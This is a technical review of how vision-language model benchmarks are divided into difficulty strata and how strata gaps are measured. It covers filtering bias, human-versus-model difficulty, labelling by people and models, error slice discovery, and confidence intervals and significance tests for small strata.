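Some benchmark designers go further and delete the items that models find easy. *VisualOverload* keeps its easy questions, so readers can still see results across the full range of difficulty, but a filtered benchmark includes only the items that remain. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, worked out how this affects the models used for filtering. For example, BigCodeBench-Hard is a set of programming tasks selected partly by keeping only those that fewer than half of a panel of models solved. A single model's result matters only when the other models' results leave a task close enough to the threshold for that result to decide. The task then stays if the model failed it and is removed if the model solved it. A panel member's own result can therefore never raise its score on the remaining tasks.

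Li measured this penalty by drawing panels at random from stored results. With eight models on the panel, a member's score on the remaining BigCodeBench tasks was 4.07 points lower than it would have been if an outside model had taken its place there. With 96 models, the penalty was 0.39 points. On MMLU, a large set of text exam questions, the penalty was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

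Models can lose points even on answers that had no part in the filtering. When Li scored panel members on the same programming tasks in a different prompt format, they still lost 1.24 points with a panel of eight. When four of the eight came from one line of models, models in that line that were not on the panel had a 0.66-point disadvantage. Keeping the labelling models separate from the tested ones is therefore not quite enough if the two sets are closely related.

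The effect may have changed some published comparisons. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, leaves out MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and four of those eight belonged to the Llama-2 line. Li compared 154 systems on the full MMLU set and on the questions that survived the filter, and found 36 pairs whose order clearly reversed. In every pair, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. The questions were also reviewed after filtering, and Li could not separate the effect of the review from that of the filter. None of this work concerns VLMs, but the argument about a model's own result is simple algebra and applies to any benchmark filtered this way.

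In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had found related problems with an automatic filter. They applied it to four language benchmarks, using 18 models in turn to decide which items were easy. On one benchmark, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking changed with the filtering model, and models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly.

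The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators had disagreed. Any definition of difficulty based on model failure carries this risk, because a good model will also fail an item if the reference answer is wrong. If 2% of VisualOverload's reference answers were wrong and all the affected questions were in the hard stratum, they would make up about 13% of it. Gavrikov and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the questions that few models solved.

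### Hard for people, hard for models

Difficulty labels based on people avoid circularity when models are being scored, but questions that are hard for people can be easy for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains questions meant to be easy for people. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

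Other studies find weak agreement instead of a reversal. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which gives VLMs cognitive tasks designed for children, reports mostly positive but small correlations between item difficulty for children and for models. The two groups differed on mental rotation, where children found flat shapes easier but models did better with three-dimensional ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, experts' ratings of easy, medium and hard barely predicted the difficulties IRT estimated from language models' answers.

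Human and model difficulty agree better in *The Shared Word* (2026), a set of Dutch word puzzles without images. Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles on which all three human attempts failed and 46.8% of those on which all three succeeded. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, solved 72.5% of the puzzles on which all three human attempts failed.

Even within one benchmark, VLMs can outscore people on some images and score far below them on others. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine scattered cues into a whole shape. On one family of images, the best VLM scored 88.24% and people scored 71.43%. On another, the best VLM scored 17.54% and people scored 88.57%. Only seven people took part, but the 71-point gap on the second family is too large to be explained by the small sample.

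Human difficulty also depends on how people see the image. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people 960 questions from ten image benchmarks, each with two answer options. Every participant worked through four viewing conditions. They averaged 66.9% when the image appeared for 80 milliseconds before the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. On one benchmark, the gap between viewing conditions reached 24 points. For one question, one person in six answered correctly after the 80-millisecond view, compared with all five who read the question first and had unlimited time. Under a cut-off such as "at least 80% of people answer correctly", many items would therefore get different difficulty labels depending on the viewing procedure.

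How people are tested also affects which models outscore them. Of the 20 VLMs that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 outscored people who had only a glimpse of the image, but only six outscored people who knew the question and could take their time. Even under the second condition, people scored only 60.6% on V\*Bench, which asks about small details in large images and where guessing gives 50%. The benchmark's published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size, and they recommend letting people zoom in. Without zooming, a "hard for people" stratum would contain many questions that are hard only because of the screen's size.

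## Who decides which stratum an item belongs to?

The people who build a benchmark usually assign its items to strata. Labels can also come from records that accompany the images, from experts who re-examine the benchmark, from language models, or from algorithms that search a model's errors for patterns. If an item is mislabeled, the model's answer counts toward the wrong stratum's score. Such mistakes usually make a real gap between strata look smaller, but they can also create the appearance of a gap where none exists.

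### Labels that come with the benchmark

For *MEGA-Bench*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) collected 505 tasks, from reading app screens to planning moves in a puzzle, with about 8,200 examples in total. They began with a draft tree of applications, such as perception, planning and coding. Sixteen annotators each took some branches, added tasks and adjusted the tree as they went. After collecting the tasks, the team labelled each one on four more dimensions: the kind of visual input, the number of images, the output format and the skills needed.

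Some of these labels, such as the number of images in a task, take no judgement to assign, but skill labels do, and they overlap. The team assigned its ten skill labels 1,189 times, an average of more than two per task. The labels also apply to whole tasks of about 16 examples each. If a task is labelled as needing text reading, so is every example in it, including any that a model could answer without reading the text.

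Fixing the labels before testing models keeps builders from choosing categories to suit the results. MEGA-Bench has only part of this protection, because the team assigned the four extra dimensions after running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the tasks to find trivial or faulty ones. Nothing suggests that those results influenced the labels, but they could have.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had almost the same overall score (54.27% and 54.21%), but Claude led on planning and mathematics, while GPT-4o led on extracting information and on knowledge. Chen and colleagues attribute Claude's lower knowledge score partly to refusals, since it often declined to name famous actors. The label "knowledge" correctly describes what those questions require, but the score doesn't reliably measure what Claude knew.

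Labels inherited from metadata, such as a patient's age or the type of camera, take even less work because someone has already recorded them, but often this metadata is missing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Metadata* that clinics may lack patients' demographic details, record devices inconsistently and keep no notes on image quality. Their method, CAPRA, estimates the missing labels from the image itself, then uses a small set of images with known metadata to correct its confidence in those estimates. If only 60% of the images it labels blurred turn out to be blurred, it should treat the next such image as 60% likely to be blurred instead of simply assigning it to the blurred group. This can work only for properties that leave a visible trace in the image.

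### Three models and a vote

Benchmarks with different labelling schemes are hard to combine, and relabelling thousands of items by hand is slow. In *OmniTaskonomy*, Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) used models for most of the relabelling. They needed one set of labels for 10,422 items from seven benchmarks to study which image-generation exercises help a model understand images.

A Gemini model first described the items and sorted them into candidate groups. People then split, merged and redefined the groups until 25 "capabilities" remained, such as counting, depth understanding and symbol recognition. Three VLMs (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8) then each assigned every remaining item to one capability. Each model received the image, question, answer options, reference answer and the same definitions. Ge and colleagues kept an item if at least two of the three models assigned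 it to the same capability.

They kept 9,444 of the 10,422 original items, and the three models agreed unanimously on 8,811 of the kept items, or 93.3%. Of the 978 items removed, only 29 were dropped because the models reached no majority. The team had removed the other 949 earlier, while refining the definitions so that every item would have one clear label. The 93.3% was therefore measured after many items that were hard to label had already been removed. The unanimous items make up 84.5% of the original set. The losses were uneven across the seven benchmarks. MMStar lost about a third of its items, while the 3D part of CV-Bench lost none.

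Four people then reviewed 250 of the labelled items, with some overlap, for a total of 400 judgements. They accepted the models' label 378 times, replaced it 10 times and were unsure 12 times. Leaving out the unsure cases, they agreed with the models 97.4% of the time.

Raw agreement can overstate how reliable annotators are, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, which Butsanets and colleagues used to check their LLM judge, corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

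Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each label 50 of 1,000 items "rare" and the rest "common", and their "rare" labels overlap on 25 items. They agree on those 25 and on 925 common items, or 95% of the total. By chance they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Kappa is more useful than raw agreement here because when one annotator says "rare", the other agrees only half the time.

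With 25 labels, chance agreement is much lower. If two annotators assigned each capability as often as it occurs in OmniTaskonomy, they would agree by chance on about 8% of items, so 97.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.97. Ge and colleagues report the same average for their reviewers.

But the reviewers saw the models' label before judging it. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, and someone who would have chosen "depth" unprompted might approve "spatial relation". Asking reviewers to label the items without seeing the models' choice would have been a stricter test. The review also provides little evidence about the smallest strata. It guaranteed only one item from each capability and drew the other 225 at random, so a capability with 20 items would usually have had one or two checked.

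Agreement among the three models is even weaker evidence. If they made mistakes independently, unanimity on 93.3% of items would mean that each was right about 97.7% of the time, since 0.977³ is about 0.933. But models learn from much of the same text and images. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they could be wrong far more often and still agree just as much, and we can't tell from the vote which is the case.

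Three careful annotators can agree on a label that doesn't describe what makes an item hard. One CV-Bench item asks "How many walls are in the image?", and the answer is one. OmniTaskonomy labels it as counting, as almost anyone would. But a model that gets it wrong is more likely to have trouble telling where one wall ends and another begins than to have trouble counting to one. Agreement shows that people or models can apply a label consistently (*reliability*), but not that the item tests the ability the label names (*validity*).

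Evidence for validity has to come from elsewhere, and Ge and colleagues' main experiment supplies a little. They trained BAGEL, an open model that can both read and produce images, to mark every object of a given kind in a picture. Its accuracy on the counting items rose, as one would expect if those items all require finding each object. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole scheme, because other results were less intuitive. For example, training on dividing a scene into surfaces helped with naming categories.

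### What made Winoground hard?

Experts who relabel an existing benchmark can change how people interpret its scores. *Winoground* (2022) tests whether models notice word order. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The model rates how well each caption fits each image. Under the main measure, the *group score*, it gets credit only if it rates both correct pairs above both wrong pairs. Random ratings would succeed on 16.7% of items. People scored 85.5%, and the best models of the time scored below chance.

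In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) checked whether Winoground's items tested only sensitivity to word order. The obvious reading of the results was that the models ignored the order and treated captions as bags of words. The team skimmed the whole set, then went through it item by item, taking 29 pages of notes that they condensed into six tags. One annotator applied the tags, the others checked them, and the group discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Because the checkers reviewed existing tags instead of assigning their own, the process, as with OmniTaskonomy, doesn't show how often independent annotators would agree.

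An item could have several tags, and 171 items had none. The table gives group scores for two of the three models that Diwan and colleagues tested, CLIP and UNITER:

| Tag | Items | Meaning | CLIP | UNITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not compositional | 30 | The swapped words change meaning, as when "leaves" is a noun in one caption and a verb in the other | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Ambiguous | 46 | A caption fits both images, or fits neither well | 13.0% | 8.7% |
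| Visually difficult | 38 | The key detail is small, blurred or in the background | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Unusual image | 56 | The scene is unrealistic or very odd | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Unusual text | 50 | The caption is awkward or ungrammatical | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The item needs common sense or outside knowledge | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| No tag | 171 | The item tests word order and little else | 8.2% | 7.0% |

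CLIP and UNITER beat chance only on the non-compositional items, whose two captions are about different things. CLIP failed all 38 visually difficult items. One of these requires a model to see the colour of a woman's eyes in a photograph where they are hard to make out. Models of that period worked with small images, so failing such an item is not evidence about how a model handles word order.

So more than half of Winoground's items tested something besides word order, and a low total score could no longer be taken as a measure of that ability alone. But the models also scored below chance on the 171 untagged items, so they looked little better. Diwan and colleagues then paraphrased the captions so that they no longer shared all their words, but CLIP's group score rose only from 9.5% to 9.75%. They concluded that the main problem was probably connecting the text to the image, and they urged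 others to report results for each tag separately. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) adopted the tags to divide items by the source of their difficulty.

Tags like these can go out of date or depend on the test setup. "Visually difficult" partly described the low resolution of 2022 models, and "ambiguous" depends on how the test presents an item. These items have a clear solution when someone compares both images and both captions together, but the models rated one image-caption pair at a time.

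A later scoring rule, from *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025), makes that comparison. It adds up a model's ratings for the two correct pairs and gives credit if the sum exceeds that for the two wrong pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 69.75% under the group score and 91.38% under this rule. The paper presents 91.38% as the first result to pass the human score of 85.5%, but random ratings would score 50% under the new rule, and the human score was measured with the stricter group score. After correcting for guessing, GPT-4.1's scores are about 64% and 83%, so most of the rise remains. Whether an ambiguous item counts as hard for a model may therefore depend on which rule the evaluator uses.

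### Groups inside a label

Winoground's re-annotators had only 400 items to read, but in medicine a single label such as "fracture" can cover thousands of images that differ in ways nobody has recorded. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call it *hidden stratification* when data contain unrecognised groups on which a model may do much better or worse than its overall score suggests. They tested image classifiers rather than VLMs, found differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups, and described three ways to look for such groups.

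In *schema completion*, an expert lists the groups in advance and labels the test images accordingly. For example, a classifier for hip fractures detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only about 90% of the subtle ones and 91% of those in one uncommon location. The method is thorough, but it can find only groups the expert thought of. It is also slow, and a new treatment that looks different on an X-ray can make the list obsolete.

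The second method, *error auditing*, starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed a chest X-ray classifier's errors on ChestX-ray14, the collection that Kale and Bajwa later used, and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no chest drain. Labels for drains then confirmed the pattern. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the positive test images showed a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than the untreated patients who are in danger.

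The main advantage of an audit is that no one has to think of a feature like drains beforehand. But the audit depends on a person noticing what the errors have in common, and a dangerous condition with only three cases in the test set may leave no visible pattern. Some of the patterns an auditor finds will also be due to chance, so a suspected group needs to be confirmed on new items.

In *algorithmic measurement*, a program first groups the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the list of numbers that the classifier computes for each image just before its answer, and used a standard clustering method to group images with similar numbers. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one, so a person looking at the two clusters would probably have noticed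 the difference.

Clustering failed on MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays that radiologists had labeled normal or abnormal. The classifier's AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware, such as screws and plates, and 0.76 for images with worn joints. But hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and the shares for worn joints were also close. Clustering can fail this way because images that look similar to a doctor may have different internal representations in the classifier.

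A radiologist who checked the original MURA labels found that they marked only 60% of the images with worn joints as abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes on worn joints may therefore have been correct answers scored against wrong labels.

### Searching for failures automatically

Later work on *slice discovery*, the automatic search for groups with many errors, tried to make the groups easier to interpret. A cluster is only a set of images, so someone still has to work out what they share. One alternative is to have a model tag every image and then search for combinations of tags with high error rates. This gives each group a name, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Tags also handle relations poorly, since "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't specify which object is hiding which.

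Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, turned the order around by stating a hypothesis first and then testing it. Their system, developed at Apple, works on models that detect or outline objects, and it has three steps:

1. A language model proposes conditions under which the tested model might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Some come from its general knowledge and others from descriptions of the actual images.
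2. A VLM looks at each object and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the condition fits.
3. A statistical test checks whether the tested model makes more errors as the score rises. If it does, the system keeps the hypothesis.

The third step is meant to catch plausible but wrong ideas. For instance, the system rejected "very distant cars" because errors did not rise consistently with the score. It kept dumpsters that look like trucks, a group few people would have listed in advance.

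To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues had experts define 42 groups of errors, half for detecting objects and half for outlining them. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the groups. For each detection group, the researchers checked the ten objects that each method ranked as the best examples. On average, 73% of GH-ESD's top ten belonged to the group, compared with 63% for HiBug2, the best tag-based method, and 28% for an adapted clustering method. GH-ESD also covered 90% of the experts' groups with 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 covered 71% with 3,666 tag combinations.

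These results probably overstate how well the method works. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged whether they matched the experts' groups. Zhang and colleagues had also replaced every prediction outside the experts' groups with the correct answer, so the test data contained none of the scattered errors that could make a false hypothesis look true. The statistical test covers many small ranges of the score and keeps the steepest rise in errors, which will sometimes be steep by chance. A more conventional test of correlation, with a correction for the number of hypotheses, performed about as well (an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.77), which somewhat eases this last concern.

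All these methods search a fixed set of items, so they can miss failures that the set barely covers, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by having a model write new questions. One VLM, the *questioner*, generates a question about a photograph. A second VLM, the target, answers it, and a third checks whether the question was valid and the answer correct. The questioner is trained with a reward for each valid question that the target gets wrong, and the reward is larger if the question differs from earlier ones.

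Qwen2.5-VL-3B served as both questioner and target on 1,000 photographs. The target failed 32.2% of the valid questions from an untrained questioner and 47.6% of those from a trained one. A separate program sorted the questions by the skills they needed. The trained questioner covered 126 skills, and the other methods covered 99 to 109. Only trained questioners reached some skills, such as spotting damage and working out how parts connect, and the target failed about half of those questions.

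Without the reward for variety, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner covered 108 skills instead of 126 and kept exploiting a small number of weaknesses with a few templates such as "How many". A search that only maximises failures can therefore give a narrower picture of what a model gets wrong.

Jain and colleagues list six skills that even their varied search missed but other methods covered, including recognising clouds and app screens. The list isn't quite reliable, because another table in the paper reports a failure rate on app screens for the trained questioner. They discarded skills with 20 or fewer questions when counting, which may explain the mismatch.

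The failure rates also depend on which model writes the questions and which one grades the answers. The stronger Qwen3-VL-8B failed 29.4% of the valid questions from a 3-billion-parameter questioner and 39.0% of those from a 7-billion-parameter one. These questions were chosen to cause failures, so the rates can't stand in for accuracy on an ordinary stratum. Human raters agreed with the grading model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 75% of its decisions about whether an answer was wrong. If the other 25% were all grading errors, equally common on right and wrong answers, a target that never made a mistake would still appear to fail 25% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have been the raters' errors, but the size of the failure rates is still much less certain than the decimals suggest.

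Automatic search is therefore best at suggesting strata that nobody had thought to label. It can't show that the list of strata is complete, and a person still has to check that the items in a new stratum belong together.

### How label errors shrink a gap

Suppose a benchmark has two strata of equal size, and a model's true accuracy is 80% on the first and 40% on the second. The labeller puts each item in the wrong stratum with probability e, whichever stratum it belongs to. Items labelled "first" are then a mixture, with a share 1 − e from the first stratum and a share e from the second. If a₁ and a₂ are the true accuracies, the observed ones are

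first: (1 − e)a₁ + e·a₂

second: (1 − e)a₂ + e·a₁

Subtracting gives an observed gap of (1 − 2e)(a₁ − a₂). With e = 0.15, the observed accuracies are 74% and 46%, and the true gap of 40 points appears as 28. At e = 0.5, the labels are random and the observed gap disappears.

Rare strata suffer far more. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 items are truly rare, that the labeller recognises 90% of these, and that it wrongly calls 5% of the common items rare:

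| | Labelled rare | Labelled common | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly rare | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Truly common | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 items labelled rare (about 27%) are actually rare. The rest are common items, and the model does as well on them as on other common items. A true gap of 40 points between common and rare items therefore shrinks to about 11. In general, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the share of rare items in the "rare" stratum and their share in the "common" stratum, which here is 0.269 − 0.002 = 0.267.

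This labeller is right on 94.9% of all items, but its kappa against the true labels is only 0.40, so checking raw accuracy alone would miss the problem.

If a person checks only the 670 items labelled rare and returns the 490 mistakes to the common stratum, the observed gap goes back up to almost 40 points. The 20 rare items that the labeller missed have little effect because they are mixed in with more than 9,000 common ones. Checking a random sample of the whole benchmark would be much less useful, since only about 1 item in 15 would be one labelled rare.

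Another option is to check only a sample from each stratum, estimate the two shares, and divide the observed gap by the difference between those shares. Here this multiplies both the gap and any random error in it by 3.75.

### When the labeller takes the test

This arithmetic assumes that label errors are independent of the model's errors. For example, common items mislabelled as rare must be no harder for the model than other common items. If the labeller tends to call items rare when their images are blurred, and the model also struggles with blurred images, the common items misplaced in the "rare" stratum will tend to be difficult ones. The observed gap could then be larger than the true one, or appear where none exists.

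The assumption is hardest to defend when the labelling model is also the one being tested. Take 1,000 questions, half of which depend on a small object in the image, and a model that is 60% accurate on both halves. The same model decides which questions depend on a small object. Suppose it labels correctly whenever it answers correctly. When it gets a small-object question wrong, however, it has sometimes overlooked the object altogether, and in 30% of those cases it files the question under "other":

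| | Right | Wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "small object" | 300 | 140 | 68% |
| Labelled "other" | 300 | 260 | 54% |

The model's true accuracy is the same on both strata, but it now seems about 15 points better at questions about small objects because it has moved 60 of its failures out of the stratum where they belong. A developer looking for weaknesses would conclude that small objects need no further work.

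OmniTaskonomy avoids the direct form of this problem because the model that Ge and colleagues trained and tested was not one of the three judges. The judges also saw the reference answers, so they were less likely to overlook the object in question. Other benchmarks can easily take both precautions. If a tested model must do the labelling, as GPT-4o did for the skill slices of Moayeri and colleagues, people can check its labels separately on the items it answered correctly and the items it got wrong. If the labels are noticeably less accurate on the items it got wrong, that model's measured gaps are unreliable, even if the labels are accurate on average.

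## How large must a gap be before it means anything?

Even with perfect labels, a gap between strata can arise by chance from which items the benchmark contains. How large a gap must be to rule out chance depends on the number of items in each stratum and on how many strata someone looked at before picking that gap.

### The margin of error for one stratum

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. A model's true accuracy is its accuracy over the whole supply, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the *standard error*, or typical size of the estimate's error, is

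SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. This margin is widest at p = 0.5, where it is 18 points for 30 items, 10 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. A benchmark of 1,000 items can therefore give a fairly precise overall score but a very imprecise score for a stratum of 30.

Asking a model each question several times averages out the variation in its answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions are in the benchmark. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds.

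The formula is unreliable for small strata and extreme scores because it calculates the noise from the observed score. A model that gets 30 out of 30 right has a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy had to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 items and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new sets of items from the observed ones and records how the score varies, also gave intervals that were too narrow. It has the same problem with perfect scores, since resampling 30 right answers always gives 30 right answers. Small strata have these problems even in a large benchmark, because each stratum needs its own interval. There is also no simple minimum size that makes the formula safe, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in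 *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, warn that the textbook rules for when to use it cannot be trusted.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible accuracy instead of the observed one. If the true accuracy were 95%, the standard error for 30 items would be 4 points, so a score of 100% would be only 1.3 standard errors away, and 95% stays in the interval. A simple *Bayesian interval* starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, updates them with the counts of right and wrong answers, and takes the middle 95% of the result. For 30 items, the methods give:

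| Right answers | Standard formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 32% to 68% | 33% to 67% | 33% to 67% |
| 29 of 30 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% | 83% to 99% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

When a model scores zero, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on its true success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The two models that found none of the 432 collapsed lungs in Kale and Bajwa's study could therefore have a true detection rate of up to about 0.7%.

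### Two models on the same items

Two models usually answer the same items, and a comparison that ignores this wastes information. Suppose model A gets 70 of a stratum's 100 items right and model B gets 60. If the scores came from separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 6.7 points. The 10-point lead would then have a margin of error of 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

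But only the items on which the models disagree show which one is better. Let b be the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's formula for paired comparisons comes to roughly

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 14 and c is 4, the margin shrinks to 8 points, and the lead is probably real. If b is 25 and c is 15, the two totals stay the same, but the margin is 12 points. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the published accuracies, so they need the item-level results or the values of b and c.

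*McNemar's exact test* uses the same counts. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 if each of the 18 disagreements were equally likely to favour either model. That probability, the *p-value*, is 3% here, below the 5% at which researchers conventionally call a result significant. A lead of five items or fewer can never be significant, however large the stratum, because even if all the disagreements favour one model, five of them give a p-value of 6%. Six give 3%. On HumanSightBench, Seed-Evolving and Qwen-3.8-Max differed by four items on counting and four on "abstract concept", so neither difference could be significant.

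Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time. This assumes that the models' answers add no randomness to the scores, as when a researcher records the probability a model assigns to the right option. With a single right-or-wrong answer per question, Miller's formula and example values give nearly 3,900 questions, and few strata in any benchmark are that large.

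### Items that share an image

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. If nine questions concern the same scan, a model that misreads it may miss all nine. If each image has m items, and a model's results on items that share an image have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 100 images with nine questions each and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.4. The 900 questions carry as much information as about 265 independent ones, and the margin at 50% accuracy grows from 3.3 points to 6.0.

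Miller gives a version for clusters of any size. Write sᵢ for the score on item i and s̄ for the average score. Then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. The added term is positive when a model tends to get items in a cluster right or wrong together. Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's language models on three text benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, and on RACE-H, another reading test, only 1.10 times.

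Items made from one template need the same treatment. *VLA-Retain* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots from images and instructions, resamples whole families of tasks, each containing an original task and its altered versions. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) instead resamples single records and acknowledges that this ignores clustering. One of its sets of 1,000 records has only 908 different images, but with so few repeated images the effect is probably small.

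Clustering often widens the intervals without changing the conclusion. In the text benchmark *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the most common ranking of the models stayed the same. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered formula gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data. More generally, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

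Splitting a benchmark can also separate questions that share an image. RadImageNet-VQA has nine questions about each scan, one in each of its nine groups. Clustering by scan therefore doesn't affect the margin of error for a single group. A gap between two groups is a paired difference, which researchers can calculate scan by scan.

### "Significant here but not there"

When two strata contain different, unrelated items, the standard error of the gap between them is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). In the anatomy test by Mayer and colleagues, which has 100 typical and 100 atypical images, GPT-5's 36-point gap has a margin of about 12 points, so it is far too large to be luck. Gemma 3 4B's gap of 6.9 points has a margin of about 14. (These margins treat the images as independent, though some share a question.)

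A common mistake is to test each stratum separately and compare which results are significant. A lead can be significant in one stratum and not in another even when it is nearly the same size in both. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on common cases, with a standard error of 4, and by 8 points on rare cases, with a standard error of 8. The first lead is significant, at 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the second isn't, at 1.0. The second lead has a larger standard error because the rare stratum has fewer items, so these results don't show that A's advantage disappears on rare cases.

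The direct test divides the difference between the two leads, d₁ and d₂, by its standard error:

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Here z is 2/8.9, or 0.2, so there is no evidence that A's lead depends on rarity.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that even very different p-values can come from results that don't differ significantly. A p-value of 0.005 usually counts as strong evidence and one of 0.2 as none, but they correspond to results 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the results come from two experiments of the same size, they differ by only 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which could easily happen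 by chance.

For small counts, exact tests are safer than a z-test. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests models on Spain's medical residency exam, including 171 questions with images. It uses McNemar's test to compare two models or two image conditions on the same questions. For rates based on different questions, it uses Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions from separate groups.

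Showing that a lead differs between strata takes much more data than showing that it exists. If a benchmark is split in half, the standard error of each half's lead is about 1.4 times that of the overall lead, and the standard error of the difference between the two leads is twice that of the overall lead. Estimating this difference as precisely as the overall lead would take four times as many items.

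### The worst of twenty strata

Suppose a researcher divides a benchmark into 20 separate strata and tests each one for an unusual score at the 5% level. If no stratum is unusual, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Chance alone can also produce large gaps between strata. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of 20 strata, and each stratum has 50 items, the standard error of each score is 6.5 points. The lowest of 20 independent scores falls, on average, about 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the worst stratum should score about 58% and the best about 82%. That is a 24-point gap between strata that are equally hard for the model. With 500 items in each stratum, the worst would still score about 66%.

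The 58% score looks like a weakness that needs fixing. If a developer retrains the model and tests it on 50 new items of the same kind, the expected score is 70% even if the retraining did nothing, and the developer will probably credit the retraining with a 12-point gain. Difficulty levels defined by the tested models' own failures mislead in a similar way.

An ordinary confidence interval for the worst stratum doesn't account for the stratum having been chosen because it scored lowest. *VLA-Retain*, which reports the worst change across several dimensions of performance, recomputes the minimum in every resample instead of reusing the interval of the lowest-scoring dimension. This accounts for uncertainty about which dimension is worst, but it doesn't remove the downward bias, because the minimum of noisy scores tends to be too low and resampling adds more noise.

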